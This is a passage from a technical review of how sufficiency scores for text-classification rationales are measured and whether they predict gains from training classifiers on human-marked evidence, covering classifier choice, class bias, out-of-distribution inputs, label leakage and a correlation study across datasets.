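- The explanations must be relevant to texts other than their own.
- The classifier must be able to interpret them.
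- The classifier must be good enough before training of the retrieval system begins.
- The retrieval system must be good enough before training of the classifier begins.

The general condition and the condition about interpretation both matter for highlights. Even a sufficient rationale may be redundant, and the model may not interpret it as intended. In the artificial task, explanations that listed only the numbers that determined the label did not help the model ignore the irrelevant ones. A person would have read the list as an instruction to do so, but the model had no means of interpreting it that way.

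Larger language models may be better at interpreting such hints. Kamp and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which adding explanations to a prompt improved the performance of models such as Mistral-7B. Those explanations came from attribution methods rather than people. They also added text at prediction time, so the improvement is not a training gain in the sense used here.

### What small gains mean for measurement

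A noisy training gain limits how well any score can predict it. Suppose researchers measure the gain on many datasets and compare it with the average sufficiency of the rationales. Part of the variation in the measured gains reflects real differences between datasets, and part is chance variation between training runs. Even a score that matched the true gains perfectly could be expected to show a correlation of no more than:

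maximum correlation = √(true variance / (true variance + noise variance))

The table applies this to hypothetical experiments in which macro-F1 has a standard deviation of 0.010 between runs, as Eilertsen and colleagues found for their model. The measured gain is a difference between two averages, so it contains noise from both.

| Training runs with and without rationales | Maximum correlation if true gains have a standard deviation of 0.005 | Maximum correlation if it is 0.010 |
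|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 3 of each | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| 25 of each | 0.87 | 0.96 |

With only one training run with rationales and one without, a perfect predictor of the gain could look like a poor one. The problem is worse when results vary as much as those of Ferreira and colleagues on Movie Reviews, where the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 5 points, more than twice the average gain. A weak correlation between sufficiency and the training gain is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers have repeated the training often enough to measure the gain reliably.

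## What can change the score besides the rationale

Errors in measuring either the sufficiency score or the training gain limit the correlation between them. The same marked words can get very different scores depending on the classifier, the class it predicts and how the context is removed. In some tasks, the marked words alone cannot determine the label. Researchers have proposed fixes for most of these problems, with partial success.

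### The choice of classifier

Carton and colleagues scored the same human rationales with four kinds of classifier on six datasets. The two simple ones were logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The others were a recurrent network and RoBERTa. RoBERTa was the most accurate, but on five of the six datasets the rationales had lower sufficiency with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or the random forest.

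A likely reason is that a classifier's probability can fall further when it starts higher. Suppose two binary classifiers both give the predicted class a probability of 0.50 when they receive only the rationale. If the first gives that class 0.99 on the full text and the second gives it 0.60, their sufficiency gaps are 0.49 and 0.10. The less confident classifier gets the better score, although the rationale is uninformative for both.

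Scores also depend on when training stops. RoBERTa's accuracy settled after about one epoch (one pass through the training set), but its sufficiency scores kept changing, most visibly on FEVER. Most of these changes were small, but Carton and colleagues warn that they could decide a close comparison. Averaging the score over several training runs would reduce this noise but would not remove a bias that all the runs share.

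Even a perfect explanation can score differently on different models. Edin and colleagues demonstrate this with two toy models that add up contributions from four inputs, which can stand for four words, so the true importance of each word is known. In one model the words contribute 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and in the other they contribute 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Both models output 1.0 for the full text. The table shows how far the output falls as words are removed, starting with the least important.

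| Model | 1 word removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | 4 removed | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions spread out | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| One dominant word | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

The average fall is the graded sufficiency score, and lower is better. The model with one dominant word scores better, although both rankings are correct. Real networks differ even more. On short Yelp reviews, the highest average fall any word ordering could produce was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the worst possible for the first model but fairly good for the second.

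Edin and colleagues' remedy is to search for the lowest and highest possible scores for each model and text, and to place the actual score between them:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Normalisation changed the order of models considerably but rarely changed the order of explanation methods within one model. On longer Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between sufficiency scores before and after normalisation was 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods, where 1 means the order stayed the same. The search takes about a minute for a 100-word text and ten minutes for a 512-token text with BERT. It also requires a ranking of the words, which human rationales usually lack.

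### Classes that win by default

If a classifier favours a class when given no text, even an empty rationale for that class can look sufficient. Carton and colleagues found this in WikiAttack, a collection of Wikipedia comments that people labelled for personal attacks. In one harmless comment, which ended "makes sense . have a good one .", the annotator marked nothing because there was no attack. This empty rationale had a bounded sufficiency of 0.971.

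Their repair compares the rationale with an empty text. If S is bounded sufficiency, then:

normalised sufficiency = (S(rationale) − S(empty text)) / (1 − S(empty text))

Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. In the worked example, the classifier gave "positive" 0.90 on the full review and 0.70 on the rationale. Suppose it gives "positive" 0.55 on an empty text:

1. Bounded sufficiency is 1 − (0.90 − 0.70) = 0.80 for the rationale.
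2. It is 1 − (0.90 − 0.55) = 0.65 for the empty text.
3. Normalised sufficiency is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.43.

The full review raises the probability of "positive" by 0.35 over the empty text, and the rationale alone raises it by 0.15, or 43% as much. If the classifier had given "positive" a probability of 0.70 on an empty text, normalised sufficiency would have been 0, but the original score would still have been 0.80.

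After normalisation, the rationales for harmless WikiAttack comments scored barely better than empty ones. That score describes them accurately, but it doesn't solve the underlying problem, which is that annotators cannot highlight something that is absent. The same is true of neutral pairs in e-SNLI. Balancing the classes isn't enough to avoid the bias either, because RoBERTa learned a strong preference for "neutral" even though the classes in e-SNLI are evenly balanced.

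The formula is also unstable when the bias is strong. Suppose the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.88 on an empty text and 0.90 on the full review. A rationale that yields 0.88 would get a normalised score of 0, and one that yields 0.90 would get a score of 1, so the whole scale covers a difference of 0.02, which could easily be noise. If the empty text yields 0.90 or more, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

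### Fragments unlike the training texts

Cutting a film review from 774 words to 82 leaves a list of disconnected phrases, unlike the whole reviews on which the classifier was trained. Many different settings of the classifier's weights can predict equally well on whole reviews but disagree about such a list. For example, if most of the short reviews in a training set were negative, a classifier might learn to treat shortness as a sign of a negative review. Deleting the context would then lower the probability of "positive" regardless of which words remained, making rationales for positive reviews look worse than they are and rationales for negative reviews look better.

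*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* argues that scores from out-of-distribution inputs partly reflect the classifier's prior bias towards some classes and the random seed used to train it. In the extreme case, the text is reduced to a single placeholder token. The classifier must still return probabilities that add up to 1, even though the text contains no evidence for any class.

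The paper's solution, Counterfactual Training, adds copies of the training texts with randomly chosen words removed, so that incomplete texts are no longer unfamiliar. This lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points and made classifiers up to 22.9 points more robust to word removal. On SNLI, sufficiency became 16.92 points worse, whereas the best and worst of three explanation methods were only about 2 points apart in DeYoung and colleagues' results for Movie Reviews. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also fine-tunes the classifier to reduce the problem, and reports better assessments of explanations than earlier metrics on several types of data.

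Retraining has a drawback for someone who wants to explain an existing classifier, because the score then describes a different one. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) raises this objection to the retraining method ROAR. The objection matters less to a team choosing training material, which doesn't need to explain the classifier that does the scoring. A more serious limitation for that team is that texts with words removed at random differ from human rationales, which keep whole phrases and concentrate on strong evidence. A classifier retrained on texts with random gaps can still give odd predictions for a string of insults.

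#### Replacing the context instead of deleting it

Another approach leaves the classifier unchanged and makes the shortened text look more natural. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) fill the gaps with words from other texts in the dataset, after excluding words strongly associated with a label. They also compare each rationale with 50 random selections of the same size. The win rate is the share of those selections that the rationale beats, so a useless rationale should have a win rate of about 50%.

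One of their examples is the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", with "gorgeous" and "seductive" as the rationale. The model's score for "positive" was 0.78 on the full phrase and 0.50 on an empty text. Deleting the other words gave a score of 0.72, and the rationale did better than 92% of random selections. Replacing them instead gave a score of 0.61, and the rationale did better than 68%.

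Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English datasets and treated a win rate of 55% against random words as positive evidence. For rationales selected by attention, switching from deleting words to replacing them moved 5 of 28 results across that threshold. The largest change was for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where the win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, the two methods gave 77.3% and 77.5%. In 18 of 56 tests with deletion, the rationale did worse than random words, which a raw sufficiency score would not have shown.

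Replacement words can bring back evidence about the label, and filtering them reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. They can also add noise that hides what the rationale contributes. When deletion and replacement disagree, no independent standard shows which is right, so Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both. With 50 random comparisons, the test takes about 50 times as much computation as a single score.

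*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite the text instead of erasing or masking words. For an instruction-tuned Gemma language model, texts with erased or masked words were often out-of-distribution, but the rewritten texts were not. Even a fluent rewrite must not add evidence for or against the label, and this is harder to check for a rewrite than for a deletion.

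#### Soft sufficiency

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, avoid removing whole words. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, and their method keeps each number with a probability equal to the token's importance score:

kept vector = original vector × random mask, where each mask entry is 1 with probability a and 0 otherwise

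Here a is the token's importance, from 0 to 1. A token with an importance of 0.8 keeps about 80% of the values in its embedding. Soft sufficiency compares the prediction from this partly masked text with the prediction from the full text, then normalises the result against an empty input. Unlike ordinary sufficiency, it can give different scores to two methods that choose the same top words but weight them differently.

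In a test, Zhao and Aletras paired explanations from five methods with random importance scores for the same texts. They counted how often each metric gave the real explanation the better score.

| Dataset | Ordinary normalised sufficiency | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.384 | 0.467 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| AG News (news topics) | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| MultiRC | 0.282 | 0.527 |
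| Average | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft sufficiency was better on three datasets and worse on AG News. Its average is still below 0.50, which a coin toss would reach if there were no ties. Some of the explanation methods may have been no better than random, so the metric may not have caused every failure. But the result gives little reason to rely on either version for fine distinctions.

Soft sufficiency also offers little for human rationales. If marked words have an importance of 1 and unmarked words 0, the method keeps every number for the marked words and none for the context, which is another form of masking. Datasets with several annotators could supply intermediate values, such as 2/3 for a word that two of three annotators marked, but most rationales come without such weights.

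### Raising the score without changing the explanation

The out-of-distribution problem also makes the metric easy to game. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper around an existing classifier. A second network inspects each input and decides whether it is an ordinary text, a rationale on its own or a text with its rationale removed. The wrapper then responds accordingly:

- For an ordinary text, it returns the original classifier's probabilities.
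- For a rationale, it gives the predicted class a probability of 1.
- For a text without its rationale, it gives the predicted class a probability of 0.

Predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stay the same, so the classifier is no more accurate and its explanations are no more informative. On Movie Reviews, F1 stayed at 92.4 while comprehensiveness for attention-based rationales rose from 0.18 to 0.89. Sufficiency had less room to improve because the classifier already gave the predicted class an average probability of 85.8% when given only the rationales. The average sufficiency gap shrank by 0.05 on Movie Reviews and by 0.20 on BoolQ.

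Random rationales also benefited from the wrapper. Hsia and colleagues summed comprehensiveness and sufficiency on Movie Reviews, where a higher total is better. Random words with the wrapper scored 0.77, while LIME, the best real method without it, scored 0.37.

Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, an earlier proposal that scores rationales with a separate model trained on randomly masked texts. EVAL-X was meant to catch label leakage, but they found two simple ways to leak the label that still got the best possible scores. Training the evaluator on masked texts therefore does not stop label leakage.

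A team that wants to buy useful rationales has no reason to build such a wrapper, but the experiment still matters to it because two classifiers can agree on ordinary texts, and so have the same accuracy, while giving the same rationales very different scores. The training gain depends on predictions for ordinary texts, which barely constrain the behaviour that determines sufficiency.

### Labels that depend on more than the marked words

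A low score can be correct but misleading. Carton and colleagues give an example from FEVER where a passage about the album *No Way Out* supports a claim about its year of release. The human rationale left out the album's title and had a bounded sufficiency of only 0.005. The marked words are useful to a reader who has the rest of the passage, but on their own they don't show which album came out that year.

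Other tasks require knowledge that the text doesn't contain. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) discusses a question about what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The reader needs to know that people usually meet friends to enjoy themselves, which a written explanation can state but highlighted words from the question cannot. However, the explanation may make little sense without the question.

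They measured this by training one model on human-written explanations alone and another on the explanations and the original input. For the commonsense questions, both models also received the answer choices.

| Dataset | Explanation alone | Explanation and input | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 98.72% | +1.05 |
| Commonsense questions, three choices | 84.84% | 90.42% | +5.58 |
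| Commonsense questions, five choices | 68.63% | 80.84% | +12.21 |

The difference for e-SNLI is probably small because its instructions asked annotators to write explanations that made sense on their own. These explanations were free text, so the figures don't measure the sufficiency of highlighted words. Wiegreffe and colleagues consider sufficiency a reasonable requirement when the task is to find information in a text, but not when it also requires reasoning or outside knowledge. This also applies to extractive rationales, because they can only contain words from the input.

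A partial solution is to keep the question or claim alongside the rationale when scoring it, as Carton and colleagues did with FEVER. This keeps the task meaningful, but it cannot supply a missing fact or show that two sentences are unrelated.

#### Good scores for words that do not settle the label

The opposite error is also possible. Under the stricter definition in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026), a rationale is sufficient only if every text that contains it has the same label. The word "great" fails this test because "not great" is negative. Even a complete text fails if it appears inside another text with a different label.

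In SST-2, 21% of the 66,973 texts had this problem. The share is high partly because the dataset includes sentence fragments as separate texts. The calculation uses only texts and labels, so the limit applies to any explanation method and any classifier that reproduces those labels.

The ordinary sufficiency score is much easier to satisfy, because it compares a rationale only with the text it came from. In a glowing review, the word "great" can have a gap of zero, but a model that learned to treat the word as decisive would still misread "not great" elsewhere. This weakens the information step, in which a good score is evidence that the marked words settle the label. It also matters for the training step, because a training gain appears on texts other than the one the annotator marked.

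Researchers can use the statistics that Weinbauer and colleagues propose to detect when a dataset makes strict sufficiency impossible, but not to identify which rationales would be useful in training.

### Which faults weaken a link with training gains

Some of these faults matter mainly when researchers compare explanation methods. If they compare LIME and attention as explanations of one classifier on one dataset, a wrapper or a crude treatment of word rankings could give the worse method a better score. These faults matter less for human rationales, which don't rank words and are marked by people who don't control the classifier. Gaming would matter again if someone trained a system to maximise the score.

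Dependence on the classifier, by contrast, does little harm to a comparison of methods within one model, as Edin and colleagues' stable rankings show. It matters more for a correlation across datasets, because each dataset normally has its own classifier, with its own typical range of scores. If differences between classifiers add as much variance to the scores as true sufficiency does, even a perfect relationship could produce a correlation of only about √(1/2) = 0.71. Noise in the training gain lowers that further. In the earlier example, with three training runs of each kind and a standard deviation of 0.010 in true gains, this noise alone limited the correlation to 0.77. If the two errors are independent, the limits multiply to about 0.55.

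However, the errors may not be independent, which could create a false link. Simple classifiers tended to give human rationales higher sufficiency, and Zaidan and colleagues' simple classifier gained far more from rationales than BERT did in later experiments. A study that mixed simple classifiers with ones like BERT might find that higher sufficiency goes with larger gains, even if the rationales themselves made no difference. Comparisons should therefore use one type of classifier.

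Class bias and out-of-distribution inputs can also weaken the link between sufficiency and classifier improvement within a single dataset. A team that keeps only the best-scoring rationales may select those for the class its classifier favours, or those that happen to resemble complete texts. Normalisation and training on incomplete texts should reduce these errors, and comparing each rationale with the same number of random words would show whether the rationales add anything.

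Better measurement would not help when the label depends on context or outside knowledge. In these cases, an insufficient rationale can still be useful in training, because methods such as attention regularisation leave the rest of the text in place. For example, the verbs "sits" and "laying" scored very badly in e-SNLI, although a model needs to compare them. With RoBERTa, human rationales scored 0.77 on average in e-SNLI and 0.85 in MultiRC. Yet the gain that Stacey and colleagues obtained on e-SNLI with BERT was one of the more reliable ones.

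## Tests on rationale-only text

A classifier can lose confidence without changing its prediction, and a team that wants higher accuracy cares mainly about the prediction. Instead of measuring the sufficiency gap, the team can show the classifier only the rationales and count how often it predicts the true label. This count provides the best evidence so far that a measure of this type can predict training gains, though only from three datasets.

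### Accuracy instead of probability

After scoring human rationales for sufficiency, Carton and colleagues trained and tested RoBERTa in three ways on each of their six datasets.

| Training texts | Test texts | What the accuracy shows |
|---|---|---|
| Full texts | Full texts | How well an ordinary classifier does |
| Full texts | Rationales only | How well the same classifier does on the inputs used for sufficiency |
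| Rationales only | Rationales only | How well a classifier does once it is used to fragments |

On four of the six datasets, at least one of the rationale-only tests gave higher accuracy than the full-text test, so a model that could mark the same words as people might do better on those datasets than one that uses the full text. The researchers had expected the full-text classifier to do best, because it has all the information and its test texts resemble its training texts.

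The sufficiency scores were poor predictors of whether the ordinary classifier gained or lost accuracy when it was given only the rationales. Accuracy fell a lot on e-SNLI, where bounded sufficiency was 0.77, and rose on MultiRC, where it was 0.85. But accuracy also fell on SST, which had almost the same score as MultiRC. Normalised sufficiency did no better, since it ranked SST above MultiRC.

One reason for the mismatch is that sufficiency is calculated without the true label. Suppose a classifier wrongly gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 for a negative review, but only 0.20 when given just the criticisms marked as the rationale. The rationale has corrected the mistake, but its bounded sufficiency is a mediocre 0.50. With two classes, every corrected mistake lowers the score, because the probability of the originally predicted class must fall from above 0.50 to below it. This could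 happen often on MultiRC, where BERT gets about a third of its answers wrong.

The size of the gap can also mislead when the classifier is correct on the full text. If its probability for the correct class falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the gap is large but the prediction stays correct, while a fall from 0.52 to 0.48 makes the prediction wrong despite the small gap.

Based on accuracy, Carton and colleagues rated the human rationales as strong for FEVER, MultiRC and Movie Reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and WikiAttack. They suggested that a test like this might predict whether a set of rationales could improve a classifier, but left that for later work.

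### Two biases in opposite directions

Two of the same researchers returned to the idea in *What to Learn, and How*. Carton, Kanoria and Tan called the measure sufficiency-accuracy:

sufficiency-accuracy = correct predictions from rationales alone / number of rationales

The result depends on whether the model's training included rationale-only text. An *unadapted* model was trained only on full texts, so rationales are out-of-distribution inputs that cause extra mistakes and make sufficiency-accuracy too low. The result also depends on how researchers remove the context, with masking giving lower accuracy than deletion on all three datasets in the study.

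An *adapted* model is trained on both full texts and rationales. With this model, deletion and masking gave almost the same accuracy, which suggests that it had adjusted to incomplete texts. However, it could also learn how annotators mark the texts of each class. Such label leakage makes sufficiency-accuracy too high.

The dataset e-SNLI is especially vulnerable because its annotators followed different rules for different labels. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, required them to highlight:

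- at least one word in the first sentence if it entailed the second;
- at least one word in each sentence if the two contradicted each other;
- words in the second sentence only if the pair was neutral.

In e-SNLI, removing the text outside the rationale leaves every neutral pair with an empty first sentence. A model could identify all the neutral pairs from this alone and, by guessing between the other two labels, reach about 67% accuracy. The share of highlighted tokens is another clue, at close to 40% in entailment pairs and 16% in neutral ones. The adapted model's sufficiency-accuracy on e-SNLI was close to 100%, and Carton, Kanoria and Tan think this leakage of the label is the probable cause.

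MultiRC rationales are much less likely to reveal the label. To build the dataset for *Looking Beyond the Surface*, Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018) asked the crowd workers who wrote each question to list the sentences needed to answer it. Workers wrote the full set of correct and incorrect answers in a later step. DeYoung and colleagues then paired each answer with the sentences for its question, so true and false answers to a question share one rationale. A classifier therefore cannot use the rationale's length or position to tell which answers are true.

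Carton, Kanoria and Tan concluded that the real potential of a set of rationales lies between the unadapted and the adapted result. For e-SNLI, that range is too wide to be very useful. Training on texts with randomly deleted words might narrow it, because this would not teach the model the annotators' habits. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, evaluated explanations with a model trained this way, but Hsia and colleagues' experiments with EVAL-X show that some leaks remain.

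### Missing words and extra words

Models that extract rationales will make mistakes, so Carton, Kanoria and Tan tested how much error a rationale can tolerate. They altered the human rationales in MultiRC by either randomly dropping marked words or adding unmarked words from the passage. An unadapted BERT then answered the questions from these altered rationales.

On MultiRC, the classifier's accuracy was 74% with intact rationales and 68% with full texts. It fell to the full-text level once about 40% of the marked words were missing, but fell far less when the same number of unmarked words were added. An extractor for MultiRC should therefore mark too many words rather than too few, and one that finds only 60% of the right words will give roughly the same accuracy as full texts.

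The other datasets left less room for extraction errors. On FEVER, an extractor would need to find more than 90% of the marked words to match the accuracy of full texts. On e-SNLI, the unadapted model did worse with rationales than with full texts, even when the rationales were intact.

When Carton, Kanoria and Tan repeated the test with adapted models, the pattern for e-SNLI reversed, and extra words now did more harm than missing ones. They suggest that precision may matter more for this dataset. Leakage would also explain the reversal. One extra word from the first sentence is enough to hide the sign that a pair is neutral, but the sign remains if a few words are missing from the second sentence. On MultiRC and FEVER, missing words still did more harm than extra ones.

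The earlier study by Carton and colleagues suggests that the results differ for reviews. They also dropped rationale words at random, but measured normalised sufficiency instead of accuracy. Normalised sufficiency fell slowly for Movie Reviews, SST and WikiAttack, and faster for MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. A reviewer who dislikes a film tends to say so several times, so losing one phrase matters little, whereas an answer in MultiRC may depend on two sentences that are only useful together.

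The six-point advantage on MultiRC is also the net result of good and bad effects. BERT gave the wrong answer for 26% of the intact rationales, but it would have answered 27% of those questions correctly from the full text. The rationales therefore made about 7% of all answers wrong, so they must have corrected about 13% to produce a six-point gain.

### A forecast and its outcome

Carton, Kanoria and Tan judged from the adapted and unadapted results that training on rationales could help a lot on MultiRC and a little on FEVER, but that the potential benefit for e-SNLI was unclear. They then trained several variants of the basic extract-then-predict model. Some put extra weight on finding the marked words, based on the results of the corruption test. Some selected whole sentences, and some tagged the important words while leaving the rest of the text visible. They also tried ignoring human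 rationales that had misled the classifier.

| Dataset | Full text, ordinary BERT | Rationales only, unadapted | Rationales only, adapted | Expected benefit | Best trained model | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 68.1% | 73.9% | Well above full text | Large | 71.2% | +3.1 |
| FEVER | 90.2% | 89.4% | Slightly above full text | Small | 91.5% | +1.3 |
| e-SNLI | 89.7% | 73.9% | Close to 100% | Unclear | 90.1% | +0.4 |

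The gains were in the expected order. They were statistically significant for MultiRC and FEVER but not for e-SNLI. Stacey and colleagues found the same 0.4-point gain on e-SNLI with a different method and many more training runs.

SST is the more telling case because its sufficiency was about as good as MultiRC's, but its rationales lowered accuracy. Sufficiency would suggest a benefit similar to MultiRC's, while accuracy would suggest little or none. A separate study by Ferreira and colleagues found no gain on SST from attention regularisation, which fits the prediction from accuracy. However, their classifier already had a macro-F1 of 94%, so it had little room to improve whatever the quality of the rationales.

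Room for improvement could also explain the three gains in the table. Ordinary BERT made more than three times as many errors on MultiRC as on either of the other datasets. Training on rationales removed about 10% of those errors on MultiRC, 13% on FEVER and 4% on e-SNLI. By that measure, FEVER benefited most, followed by MultiRC, but the forecast put those two in the opposite order.

Three datasets are very few. A random ranking would match the order of the gains one time in six, and almost no result could contradict a forecast of "unclear". The forecast for e-SNLI also depended on a judgement about leakage. Results from the adapted model alone would have suggested a gain of up to 10 points, and results from the unadapted model alone would have suggested a heavy loss. Carton, Kanoria and Tan had good reasons to distrust both figures, but they did not propose a rule that another team could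 apply to a new dataset. They also ran the experiments that tested their own forecast.

The reported gains are probably somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of 72 variants for MultiRC and FEVER and of 36 for e-SNLI. Suppose 72 equally good models differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If researchers chose the one with the highest test score, it would beat the average by about 1.2 points, nearly the whole gain on FEVER. The significance test compares two trained models on the same texts, so it does not measure how much either score would change if the model were retrained.

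Luck is less likely to explain the gain on MultiRC. In a regression across the variants, selecting whole sentences, weighting the marked words and tagging instead of hiding were each associated with 1.2 to 1.7 points of extra accuracy. But MultiRC was the main dataset in the corruption test that inspired some of these changes. The methods may suit MultiRC better, which would produce a larger gain there even if sufficiency-accuracy had no predictive value.

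All three tasks also involve judging whether a passage supports an answer to a question, a claim or another sentence. Carton, Kanoria and Tan warn that their results may not hold for sentiment analysis, where the evidence is often scattered through the text and repeated.

### What a deployed model can reach

A model tested on human rationales receives only the words that annotators marked as evidence for the label. Its accuracy can be much lower in deployment, where it receives the whole text and has to identify the relevant words itself.

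Part of the shortfall arises because annotators usually know the label. In a mixed review labelled "negative", they mark the complaints and skip the praise, so the rationale makes a doubtful case look clear. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example with a computer-selected explanation. A patient's full notes might imply a 55% chance of readmission to hospital, but an explanation that omits "denies" from "denies chest pain" could make the chance look like 80%.

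They proved that this can inflate results even for an ideal predictor, one that knows the true probability of each label given any set of words. If the selection uses the true label, then for some data:

average log P(label | selected words) > average log P(label | full text)

This inequality can never hold if the selection depends on the text alone, as it does for a deployed model, which has no access to the label. Real classifiers are not ideal, and irrelevant text can distract them, so a good selection may still help. But some of the advantage of human rationales may come from the annotator knowing the label.

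In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) measured the shortfall on five datasets. They compared a model that used the full text with one that received human rationales in both training and testing, and with several that had to select their own sentences. The table shows F1 scores weighted by class size, with the best of the self-selecting models in the last column.

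| Dataset | Full text | Human rationales | Model selects its own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 91.8 | 88.8 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 76.6 | 66.4 |
| Movie Reviews | 91.0 | 97.0 | 86.0 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 85.9 | 65.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 71.7 | 70.8 |

On all five datasets, models scored higher with human rationales alone than with the full text, by almost 10 points on MultiRC. On four of the five, this advantage disappeared when the model had to select the rationales itself. These models learned from human rationales for some or all of the training texts, except on BoolQ, where the best model was trained without any.

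Evidence Inference, a collection of clinical trial reports, is the exception, but the comparison is uneven. The articles were too long for the full-text model, so Paranjape and colleagues gave it one passage chosen by word overlap with the question. Only 51.8% of those passages contained a human rationale. The successful self-selecting model also used SciBERT, a version of BERT pre-trained on scientific papers.

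A model that finds its own rationales occasionally scores higher than one given the full text. *Plausible Extractive Rationalization through Semi-Supervised Entailment Signal* (2024) reports 94.2 on FEVER with rationales and 93 with the full text. But a high score for such a system may reflect label leakage. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this leakage in systems that train a selector and a predictor together.

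Accuracy on human rationales is therefore best treated as a rough ceiling for models that predict from extracted words alone. It is only rough because an unadapted model underestimates what the words can support. The ceiling does not apply to methods that let the model see the full text. The best models that Carton, Kanoria and Tan trained for FEVER and e-SNLI tagged the important words and kept the rest. Both did better on ordinary texts than unadapted BERT did on human rationales, by 16 points on e-SNLI. A poor result on rationale-only text is a reason to avoid extract-then-predict models, but attention regularisation or tagging may still improve the classifier.

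## The correlation study

Kamp and colleagues tested whether rationales with smaller sufficiency gaps bring larger training gains, using six datasets and four models, and found no reliable link. But with only six datasets, a correlation has to be almost perfect to be statistically significant, so a moderate link remains possible. They also analysed individual texts, where large gaps tended to go with correct predictions, the opposite of what they expected. Part of that pattern follows from the way they calculated the gap.

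### Fourteen tasks and four models

Four of the datasets were AURC-8, SST, HateXplain and e-SNLI. Kamp and colleagues made the other two, CoNLL-chunk and CoNLL-NER, from older collections of language annotations. In CoNLL-chunk, the classifier must decide whether a sentence contains a certain type of phrase, and in CoNLL-NER whether it contains a certain type of name. The rationale is the phrase or name. For example, in "Maria Lopez flew to Oslo", the rationale for "contains a person" is "Maria Lopez".

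Some datasets have several versions, which gives 14 tasks in all.

| Dataset | Versions | Classes | Training texts | Share of text marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC-8 | Familiar topics; unseen topics | 2 | 4,193; 4,000 | 41% |
| SST | One | 2 | 6,917 | 46% |
| HateXplain | Words that any annotator marked; words that all annotators marked | 3 | 15,379 | 19% |
| e-SNLI | One | 3 | 549,339 | 21% |
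| CoNLL-chunk | Adverb phrases; adjective phrases; subordinate clauses; particles | 2 | 8,936 | 1% |
| CoNLL-NER | People; organisations; locations; miscellaneous names | 2 | 14,041 | 7% |

BERT and ModernBERT use the words on both sides of each token, while Pythia and GPT-Neo use only the words before it. All four are small, with 110 to 160 million weights. Kamp and colleagues trained each model three times per task with ordinary training and three times with attention regularisation, then tested it on texts without any marks. They measured the benefit as a ratio:

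gain ratio = F1 with attention regularisation / F1 with ordinary training

A ratio of 1.14 means that F1 rose by 14%. They also trained each model to find the rationale words and compared it with a baseline that gives every word the more common label:

word-finding ratio = F1 of the trained model on words / F1 of the baseline on words

They expected both ratios to be higher where the sufficiency gap was smaller.

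### Mostly negligible gains

Of the 56 gain ratios, 46 are between 0.97 and 1.03. The table shows the other ten. Its F1 scores after regularisation are calculated from the published ratios.

| Model | Task | Ordinary F1 | Gain ratio | F1 with rationales | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | HateXplain, any annotator | 0.499 | 1.22 | 0.61 | 1.19 to 1.25 |
| BERT | AURC-8, unseen topics | 0.692 | 1.14 | 0.79 | 1.10 to 1.18 |
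| ModernBERT | HateXplain, all annotators | 0.547 | 1.14 | 0.62 | 1.04 to 1.23 |
| Pythia | HateXplain, any annotator | 0.582 | 1.07 | 0.62 | 1.00 to 1.14 |
| ModernBERT | Adjective phrases | 0.412 | 1.05 | 0.43 | 0.87 to 1.23 |
| GPT-Neo | Subordinate clauses | 0.570 | 1.04 | 0.59 | 0.97 to 1.14 |
| ModernBERT | Adverb phrases | 0.731 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| GPT-Neo | Particles | 0.577 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.83 to 1.10 |
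| Pythia | AURC-8, familiar topics | 0.741 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Pythia | AURC-8, unseen topics | 0.712 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.83 to 1.05 |

BERT's F1 on unseen topics rose substantially, bringing it close to the 0.81 that ordinary BERT reached on familiar topics. But the other three models did slightly worse on unseen topics after the same treatment, so the rationales alone cannot explain BERT's gain.

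The ratios make ModernBERT's gains on HateXplain look more impressive than they are. Even with rationales, ModernBERT scored below BERT without rationales, which had an F1 of 0.660 or higher. Without rationales, ModernBERT did worse than BERT on 13 of the 14 tasks, even though it is a newer design. Kamp and colleagues mostly kept the default training settings and used a much lower learning rate for some ModernBERT runs. ModernBERT may therefore have been poorly trained, and the attention loss may have partly made up for that.

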